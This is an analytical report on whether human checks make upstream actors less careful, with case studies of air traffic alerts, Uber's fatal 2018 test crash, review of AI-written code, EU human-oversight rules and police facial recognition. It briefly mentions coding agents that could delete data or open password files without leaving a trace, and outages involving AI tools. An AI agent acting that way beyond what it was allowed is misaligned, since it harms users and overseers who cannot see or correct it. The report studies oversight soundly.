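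About 47% of the alerts were false. The researchers found no sign of a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers who receive many false alarms start ignoring the true ones. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts or respond late to them more often, and these centres did not have more losses of separation.

Controllers also often acted before the alert appeared. This finding bears most directly on upstream relaxation, because a controller who relied on the computer to spot conflicts would wait for the alert. The finding is a little stronger because the study misses much of the controllers' most timely work. If a controller resolves a conflict early enough, no alert appears and the case is not among the 497.

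But all these controllers had an alert available, so the recordings cannot show whether they would have acted even earlier without one. Any relaxation caused by the alert is already part of the baseline, as with the first readers of mammograms.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at American en-route centres were unnecessary, as were 44% at the facilities that handle traffic near airports. They based the estimates on how long alerts lasted, how often controllers responded and when. If controllers sometimes ignored an alert that mattered, this method could count it as unnecessary and make the controllers look more careful than they were.

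A high rate of nuisance alerts can also be a sign that controllers are doing their job well, because EUROCONTROL counts an alert as a nuisance if the controller had already anticipated the situation. Some of the alerts that annoy controllers may be unnecessary only because the controllers acted first.

The worst false-alert rate comes from a system covering high-altitude airspace in West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, a 2024 conference paper, reports that experts judged 313 of the system's 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. The study traces part of the problem to technical causes. With two genuine warnings in almost a year, controllers there had little opportunity to see an alert save them from a mistake, much as Bertović's inspectors never saw their imaginary partner catch anything.

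Controllers may still rely on an alert system despite its false alarms. A controller who is tired of false alarms may ignore an alert when it sounds but still trust the system to catch every real conflict, and so search the screen less carefully while it is silent. Wickens and colleagues measured what happened around alerts, but this relaxation would happen mostly in the quiet periods between them.

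Comparing losses of separation before and after a centre installed alerts could easily mislead. Alerts help prevent these losses, so the total could fall even if controllers were creating more conflicts. Alerts also make the remaining losses harder to overlook, so the recorded total could rise without any change in controllers' work. Traffic and procedures usually change as well. A more useful measure is the number of conflicts each controller leaves unresolved until an alert would be due, whether or not alerts are switched on.

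Controllers learn when their errors are caught and may have to explain them, which gives them a reason to stay careful that the first nurse in a double-check often lacks. The ground alert appears on the controller's own screen, and EUROCONTROL recommends recording every alert electronically and analysing its cause. After TCAS has told a crew to climb or descend, both the pilot and the controller should file an incident report. In the terms used for the benefits clerk, *z* is therefore well above zero.

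## Uber's test car in Tempe and its human safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Unlike the safety nets in air traffic control, which check a person's work, the operator was checking a machine. If the operator's presence made anyone else less careful, it would have been the developers who wrote the software and the managers who put the car on the road.

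The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by her phone. But its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also describes how much Uber had left for her to do.

### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown, then predicted the object's path from its label and past movement. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the record of past movement.

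| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Label changes to unknown; software treats her as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle | Looking down |
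| 1.5 | Label changes to unknown; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label changes to bicycle; software predicts a collision and holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans to slow gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the record of her movement across the road, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

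By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to allow time for it to check that the danger was real or for the operator to take over. If hard braking could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake up to its limit. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

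*NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Fatal Uber Crash* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) repeats the investigators' early statement that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrects this: the system did alert her, but only a fifth of a second before impact, which was too late to help.

Besides imposing the one-second delay, Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum allowed. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking within these limits starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 32 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

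The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash. But the operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She had once looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. According to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), she told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's systems. Records from the car's tablet showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

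The NTSB called this automation complacency, meaning that people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Like the nurse who trusted the doctor and pharmacist, she was relying on an earlier step in the process. Her inattention therefore lowered *d*, the share of the machine's errors that the human check caught, and was not upstream relaxation.

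### What Uber left to the operator

The NTSB's reports give Uber's reasons for most of the choices that left the car dependent on its operator.

| Choice | Reason given | Did Uber point to the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back braking for one second | False alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres | Yes, she was expected to take over |
| Not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash | Emergency braking could make the car drive erratically | Yes, she was expected to step in |
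| Switch off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | No |
| Use one operator instead of two | A new tablet simplified the work, and Uber could run more cars | Yes, it said one person could do both jobs |
| Rarely review video of operators | None | No |

The braking rules are the clearest case of reliance on the operator. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes her as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. But the software did not alert her when it began to delay braking, so the extra second was useful only if she had already seen the danger herself.

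Uber switched off Volvo's systems because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that, with its automatic braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's brake commands should take priority. The problem could therefore be solved, and having an operator may have made it seem less urgent, but nobody at Uber is on record as saying so.

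Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, teaching them to look out for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. Uber knew about the hazard and prepared its operators for it, but its software could not anticipate it. It looks as if Uber left a known weakness for its operators to cover, though a careful company might do the same while it worked on a better version. The NTSB does not report why Uber's developers had left the problem unsolved.

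Removing the second operator weakened the human check itself. Until autumn 2017, that operator sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Braking was not part of the job, but the NTSB thought a second person might have spotted a hazard and would have reminded the driver of her responsibilities. After the change, the driver also had to record events, so she occasionally had to look away from the road. Fortune (2019) notes that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people in each car.

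Uber also had evidence that its operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers reviewed in-car video and found 18 operators breaking the phone policy. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers usually reviewed video only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

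### Risk compensation, production pressure or inexperience

Uber's developers could accept a self-driving car that would not brake hard to soften a crash because they expected a person to brake. That design would have been very hard to defend with nobody in the driver's seat, which supports the risk-compensation interpretation. The operator also made it possible to test unfinished software at 45 mph on a public road, so the case resembles Sagan's overcompensation.

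A safety driver's purpose is to let a company test software that is not ready. The NTSB accepted that a system prone to false alarms could reasonably delay a manoeuvre briefly. Needless hard braking has its own dangers, and in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB objected that Uber combined the delay with a refusal to brake hard afterwards and the removal of Volvo's system, which left too few other protections.

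Uber's cars in Tempe always carried at least one operator, so there is no period without human review to use for comparison. The developers relied on the safety driver, but we can't tell whether they would have fixed the software sooner without her. They might have built the same software and kept it on a test track.

Some evidence suggests production pressure. Uber said moving to one operator let it add test cars, and by the time of the crash it kept 40 in Tempe. The NTSB does not report that Uber gave cost or a deadline as a reason for any of its choices. As with the Challenger launch, production pressure and trust in a backup could have worked together, since a manager who wants more cars on the road has a motive to trust the people supervising them.

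Inexperience explains some facts that the other two readings do not. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety manager for road testing and no formal safety plan. The head of operations did the safety manager's job without a background in safety. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the unit had a technical team working on system safety, so the gap was mainly in how it ran its tests. Streetsblog reports that Uber admitted underestimating how hard the operators' task would be.

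Uber rarely checked that the operator was watching, had no fatigue policy and applied its drug-testing policy inconsistently. Managers who had knowingly made her their main protection would have had good reason to check. This looks more like a failure to ask how good the human check was than a calculated trade of one protection for another. But both could be true, because developers who overestimate *d* will leave too much to the operator, just as the benefits clerk leaves too much to the second reviewer when he overestimates that reviewer.

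### Changes at Uber and the criminal case

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched on. The new software braked without the one-second delay, even when it could only reduce the force of a crash. It also kept the record of an object's past movement when the object's label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with this software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

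Uber said that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. This does not prove the delay was unnecessary in Tempe, because Uber had also changed much else in the software and was now driving much more slowly.

Uber also strengthened the human check. Two people rode in each car, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber improved the software at the same time, so developers don't always make their software less cautious when the later check improves. But a death and a federal investigation had given Uber strong reasons to improve both, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when a company improves a check in ordinary times. Another developer has since acquired the unit, and the agency closed its recommendation to Uber in April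 2024, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

If the overseer takes the blame for errors she misses, the developers lose less from an uncorrected error (*H* in the earlier expression) and have less reason to take care. Laws that place responsibility on human overseers could have the same effect. Uber still faced consequences, however. It settled with members of Herzberg's family, lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation.

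### Safety monitors in robotaxis

Some robotaxi companies still use people in this role. Tesla put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat when it opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Waymo runs a large commercial service with no employee in the car. Its remote staff respond to requests for help from the cars but don't watch constantly for mistakes.

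To tell whether developers rely too heavily on monitors, outsiders need to know how often the monitors step in. Suppose a fleet gets into ten dangerous situations in a million miles and its monitors prevent nine crashes. If the software gets worse and causes 20 such situations over the same distance, but the monitors prevent 19 crashes, the record still shows one crash even though the software is twice as dangerous.

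American rules reveal more about crashes than about interventions. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the crashes that a monitor prevented. When Tesla's Austin service opened, Texas did not require the company to publish its monitors' interventions. California was stricter. According to the NTSB in 2019, the state required companies testing with an operator on board to report every year how often the operator or the system ended self-driving.

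These counts can mislead too. The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk's criticism that a company could improve its figures by making the system slower to hand over control, which might be more dangerous. A company whose operators take over at the first doubt would also look worse than one whose operators wait. Counting only the interventions that prevented a crash would be more informative, but someone would have to replay every intervention in simulation to learn what the car would have done.

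Removing monitors from part of a fleet offers a more direct test. If a company makes its software more cautious just before the monitors leave, it may have been relying on them to compensate for weaknesses it could have fixed earlier. Engineers would have to compare the software's behaviour on the same recorded situations before and after the change, because companies are likely to remove monitors first on the routes where their cars already drive best.

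## AI-written code and the human reviewer

Software companies also check their products in stages and record most of the checks. Developers improve a program one change at a time, and in many companies an AI tool called a coding agent now writes the change. The developer who asked for it should read and correct it before submitting it to colleagues. One of them reviews it and either approves it or asks for corrections, and automatic tests check whether the program still works. Someone then merges the change into the shared program, and the company releases the new version. If the change causes trouble, developers can revert it, restoring the old code.

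The developer who submits the code is like the clerk in the benefits office, and the colleague's review and the tests are later checks. With upstream relaxation, the developer would read the agent's work less carefully because a colleague will read it too. Developers who wrote all their own code knew at least roughly what was in it, but a developer can now submit a change that no human has read.

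### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. Some of the increase had other causes, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

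Reviewers could not keep up with the number of changes, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of changes that received | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

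Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. Developers still merged most changes (85%, down from 91%), and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of changes.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

Reverts reflect escaped errors, which depend on both the upstream error rate *e* and the share *d* that later checks catch. If 10% of changes are faulty when developers submit them, and review and testing catch 80% of those, then 2% of all submitted changes are faulty and escape. Very different combinations would produce the same result, such as 20% faulty and 90% of those caught.

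| Faulty when submitted | Share caught later | Faulty when merged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |

If the company's AI reviewers were good at finding faults, submissions could have become twice as bad without changing the revert rate, as in the second row. If the reduced human review caught fewer faults, submissions must have improved, as in the third row.

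Even a constant *e* would not show that developers were as careful as before, because the agents were improving. Suppose the share of faulty drafts fell from 20% to 10%, while developers stopped checking and so went from catching half of the faults to catching none. Then 10% of submissions would be faulty both before and after.

Counting reverts also misses many errors, since developers often repair a faulty change with another change. He and colleagues looked for such repairs. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the company's code than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The researchers could not link a fix to the change that had caused the fault. They conclude that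 quality did not drop suddenly, but do not rule out slower damage.

### How carefully developers check before they submit

The company's records contain a few clues to how carefully developers checked their own changes before submitting them. For changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, the time from the first saved version to submission was about 3% shorter when the change was AI-labelled. A developer who submitted an agent's work unread could be much quicker than that, but the small difference doesn't rule out less careful checking. The interval can include writing as well as checking, so the total could hide a large change in either.

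AI-labelled changes also had about 56% more lines, which makes them harder to read properly. They drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes but went through no more rounds of correction. The extra comments could mean that developers had left more faults, or that reviewers were more wary of AI-written code. The study does not count the defects found at first review, which would be a more useful measure. It also does not show whether developers were testing their work more thoroughly, because it groups test changes with other maintenance.

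There is plenty of testimony that some developers leave their colleagues to read the AI-written code they submit. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) analyses 978 online posts about AI-assisted development. One reviewer describes feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another complains that colleagues use reviewers to work out what is wrong with an agent's code and what to tell it next. A submitter who can pass a reviewer's comments straight to the agent loses little when a fault is found, so *z*, the penalty for being caught, is low. But people who post complaints have probably had worse experiences than most, and they are guessing at what the submitter did. Some submitters might have left the code unread even if nobody was going to review it.

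Records from the agents depend less on opinion. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, such as running a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

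Anthropic, which sells the agent, thinks experienced users are moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would probably rise anyway once people turned approvals off. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching a mistake. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study records growing trust in the agent, at a stage before any colleague reviews the code, and does not compare users who expected such a review with users who did not.

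A survey of 203 developers is a better test of whether they are counting on colleagues. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked them about reading the code an agent writes and about approving the actions it takes along the way. An agent might delete data or open a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

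A developer who relied on a colleague would do the opposite. She would skim the code, because the colleague will see it, and check the actions carefully, because the colleague may never learn about them. Habit better explains the approvals, since people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. However, developers in the survey may have exaggerated how carefully they read code, and the 61% leaves out those who admitted to reading less of it, who are the most likely to be relying on someone else to check it.

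Two findings from other research also suggest that developers may think the code is good, rather than be relying on a later reviewer. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a literature survey, cites eye-tracking evidence that people look less at AI-generated code, and suggests overconfidence as the reason.

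### Whether a colleague will really look

A developer who relies on a colleague's review may not get one. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written changes in popular open-source projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged changes that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Someone may have looked without leaving a comment, but these figures suggest that unreviewed changes are common.

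*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reaches a different result because it first calculates each project's rate of unreviewed changes. A few very active projects can supply most of the unreviewed changes and so dominate a combined total. In the median project, almost no changes went in without review, whether a person or an agent had written them. Where projects did skip review of agents' work, they skipped it for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes, which looks like a sensible way to focus reviewers' attention.

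Reviews may also be getting less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human comments per thousand lines of code fell across 224 organisations, for both AI-assisted and other changes. This could be because reviewers were tired or the code was wordier. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes by four of the five agents studied received more comments than human changes, even though projects merged the agents' changes faster.

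Replacing a human reviewer with an AI one might change the submitter's behaviour even if both catch the same faults. In interviews for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described accountability to their colleagues as a kind of social contract. When an AI system reviewed their code, they felt accountable mainly to their own professional standards, and one engineer worried less about upsetting the reviewer. An AI reviewer may therefore lower *z* without lowering *d*, which would give developers more reason to relax. The company that doubled its output replaced only part of its human review with AI review, and its records do not show whether anyone submitted rougher work as a result.

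### Senior approval at Amazon

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, The Decoder reported, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon now required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. According to Fortune (2026), the company also says junior and mid-level engineers do not need this approval. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

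Internal documents suggest that Amazon planned some extra scrutiny. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a briefing listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting. A senior vice president wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to releases affecting the most critical parts of the site. This could equally mean senior approval, more tests or slower releases, so the reported rule remains unconfirmed.

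Amazon has confirmed a different rule at its cloud computing business, AWS. The Stack reports that, after a disruption to one of its services, the company said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". Production access is the ability to alter the systems customers are using. Amazon did not explain who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by AI agents.

Amazon employees told the Financial Times about two outages involving AI tools, though the company denies that the second affected AWS. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* says the engineers in both cases did not need a second person's approval, contrary to normal practice. If so, expecting a colleague to check the change cannot have made them careless. They seem to have trusted the agent, and there was no later check.

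None of these accounts includes error rates from before and after the new measures, or information on whether engineers began to prepare their work differently. A rule requiring senior approval could produce either the accountability effect or the divided responsibility that worried Deming. If the rule covers only AI-assisted changes, an engineer in a hurry could avoid it by not disclosing the use of AI.

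### The Lucent inspection trial

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes a randomised trial of code review in a live project, long before coding agents. The researchers worked with developers at Lucent Technologies who were building programming tools for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months, they randomly varied how the company inspected new code. Each inspection used one or two teams, with one, two or four reviewers per team. The reviewers read the code separately, then met to agree on a list of defects for the author to repair.

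The trial covered 88 inspections. Teams of two found more defects per thousand lines than a single reviewer, but teams of four, the company's normal practice, found no more than teams of two. Adding a second team helped only when each team had one person. Some of the groups were small, with 13 inspections by a team of four and seven by a single reviewer, so the trial could have missed modest differences.

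The evidence is mixed on whether social loafing explains the poor return on larger teams. Members of four-person teams each found about as many defects as members of two-person teams when reading alone before the meeting, so they do not seem to have tried less hard. But larger teams dismissed more of the suspected defects at the meeting, and some of those may have been real.

The two-team result is harder to explain without some loss of effort. Two teams inspecting the same code rarely found the same defects, so two teams of two should have found about twice as many as one. They did not find significantly more, which suggests that each team found fewer than it would have as the only team. Reviewers may have relaxed because another team would also look, as partners did in the Berlin simulation. But the number of defects found varied greatly between pieces of code, and Porter and colleagues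 do not report what each team knew about the other.

The trial could not show whether programmers took less care when they expected more reviewers. The researchers chose the number of reviewers only after a programmer had finished a piece of code and asked for an inspection, so the prospect of four reviewers rather than one could not have made the programmer less careful. This made the comparison of inspections fairer, since the code came to each kind of inspection in much the same state. To test the programmers' care as well, the researchers would have had to tell them how many people would inspect the code before they started writing.

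## Rules that require human oversight of algorithms

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes those used in hiring, policing and deciding claims for public benefits. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware that they may trust it too much. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act usually requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

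None of these requirements applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, already restricts significant decisions that a machine makes with no human involvement.

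In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of human oversight, in which a person can only stop the machine or let it continue, makes the final choice, or works with the machine throughout. They argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act takes too simple a view of these arrangements.

### Green's argument and the moral crumple zone

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Green argues that they rely on oversight that people are mostly unable to provide. In the studies he reviews, people tended to override algorithms in ways that made decisions worse, and explanations of an algorithm's output could make them trust it more even when it was wrong.

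Green's second criticism is that rules promising a human check let agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with those problems. Green argues that if the court would not allow COMPAS without oversight, it had little evidence that oversight justified allowing it.

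Green supports this argument for upstream relaxation with examples, but does not measure how carefully agencies test their systems with and without an oversight rule. The argument also depends on how bad the oversight is. If judges caught 80% of the program's errors, relying on them could be reasonable. The earlier experiment, in which human oversight made people more willing to use automated recommendations, gives Green some support, though it measured people's use of a system rather than the care taken in building it.

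Green thinks the rules would weaken responsibility even if oversight worked, because they move blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation, and so did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

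The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because a human overseer can take the blame for a failure that others designed, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues add that a faulty system may then stay in use. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) see the same danger for people who use AI agents, who may have a pause button but no way to tell when to press it. The safety driver in Tempe partly fits Elish's description because she was the only person to face charges over the crash, but she was also watching her phone.

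### A model of who should pay

Whether blaming the overseer makes developers careless depends on what else gives them a reason for care. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a developer who sells an AI system to an expert, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate. Surgery helps some patients and badly harms others, and without further information the expected harm is too great to justify it. The AI's accuracy is the share of its recommendations that are not hallucinations, and a hallucinated recommendation is no better than a coin toss. Events happen in this order:

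1. The developer begins with a publicly known level of accuracy, decides in private whether to pay for improvements, and sets a price.
2. The doctor sees the price but not the improvements, and decides whether to buy.
3. The AI recommends for or against surgery.
4. The doctor can spend effort on checking the recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations.
5. The doctor decides whether to operate. If surgery harms the patient, her reputation suffers, and either she or the developer pays damages.

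When the doctor is liable, she bears the full cost of a bad operation, so she checks whenever checking is worth the effort. She checks a moderately accurate system, but ignores a very poor one and follows a very good one without checking. The developer makes no improvements because it pays no damages and can't charge more for accuracy that the doctor can't see.

When the developer is liable, it improves the system to reduce the damages it expects to pay, but the doctor has less to lose from a mistake. If she also cares little about her reputation, she operates whenever the system recommends it, without checking the recommendation.

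The table applies the model to the paper's example figures. In this example, surgery would harm 30% of patients, a check exposes 80% of hallucinations, and the doctor has only minor concerns about her reputation. The last column shows the combined gain to doctor and developer after damages, in units where an operation is worth 4 to the doctor and harm to a patient counts as a loss of 20.

| Starting accuracy | Who is liable | Accuracy after improvements | Does the doctor check? | Patients harmed | Combined gain |
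|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doctor | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Doctor | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |

Fewer patients are harmed when the doctor is liable, even though the system is less accurate. But at a starting accuracy of 80%, developer liability gives the larger gain, because more patients get operations that help them and the doctor saves the effort of checking. With these figures, doctor liability becomes the better rule when starting accuracy is below about 65%. De Chiara and colleagues prove that, in their model, operator liability can be the better rule only if it gets the operator to check.

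The model also shows a developer relaxing because of a later check. Suppose that the developer is liable, but the doctor checks anyway to protect her reputation. Let *q* be the chance that surgery would harm the patient, *L* the damages, and *d* the share of hallucinations that her check exposes. If the developer expects no check, it improves accuracy until the cost of a further small improvement reaches *qL*/2. The half is there because a hallucinating system recommends surgery half the time. If the developer expects a check, it stops at

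(1 − *d*)*qL*/2.

With *d* at 80%, the developer's reward for accuracy falls to a fifth of what it was, just as the benefits clerk's incentive to be careful did under quiet repair. A better check can therefore lead to a less accurate system. Some of that decline is sensible, because accuracy is worth less when someone catches the errors. But the developer ignores the value of accuracy to the doctor, so it can let accuracy fall too far.

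These results depend mainly on the assumption that buyers cannot see the developer's improvements. If they could, the developer could charge for them, and operator liability would produce both the right amount of checking and the right accuracy. The case for operator liability also depends on the activity being dangerous. When surgery is safe enough to be worthwhile without the AI's advice, the doctor checks equally often under either rule, so developer liability is always better.

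De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the doctor has checked. In their model, doctors then check too much, sometimes just to escape liability, and a court has to establish whether they checked. The model omits competition and reputation, either of which might keep a real developer careful.

The model has not been tested against data, and it concerns who pays damages, which Article 14 does not specify. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from the makers of defective AI products without proving fault. In Europe, a human overseer may therefore protect a developer from criticism more than from lawsuits.

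### The cost of keeping reviewers alert

Liability and pay are both ways to make people check an algorithm's output. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI makes fewer errors, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final decision is right. Checking a decision takes effort she values at $1 and catches 80% of errors. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, checking makes the final decision 8 percentage points more likely to be right, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to justify the effort. The minimum rises to $125 if the system is wrong 1% of the time, and to $1,250 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Since nearly every decision is right, the office would pay the bonus nearly every time.

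*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that this cost grows without limit when pay depends only on observed accuracy. An office could avoid the problem by paying reviewers for something else, such as finding errors it has planted.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation might rationally prefer a less reliable system because its errors keep people engaged. The organisation would then be deliberately accepting weaker output from the system in exchange for better human review.

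### Facial recognition in the British police

A decision by British police chiefs comes close to a documented case of accepting a weaker system with human review as the safeguard. Police forces use software to compare pictures of suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns possible matches that score above a set threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator checks the results and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and looks for other evidence. The officer knows that the operator has confirmed the match, so the second check is not blinded.

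Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, use internal police documents to report that police chiefs learned of bias in their facial recognition software in September 2024. Independent tests had found that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The chiefs raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, or from 14,000 to 3,500 a month at the Home Office's figure of 25,000 monthly searches.

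Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives false positive rates of 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects in the published tests. The Home Office responded that it had bought a better algorithm and that the police were confident their training and procedures protected the public in the meantime.

The recorded reason for lowering the threshold again was the loss of leads, a form of production pressure. Human checks were already in place, and officials cited them as protection, but the documents do not show that police chiefs would have kept the higher threshold without them. A lower threshold can also be reasonable when people review the results, because a higher one discards correct matches along with false ones. Whether it was reasonable here depends on how many false matches the operators and officers reject.

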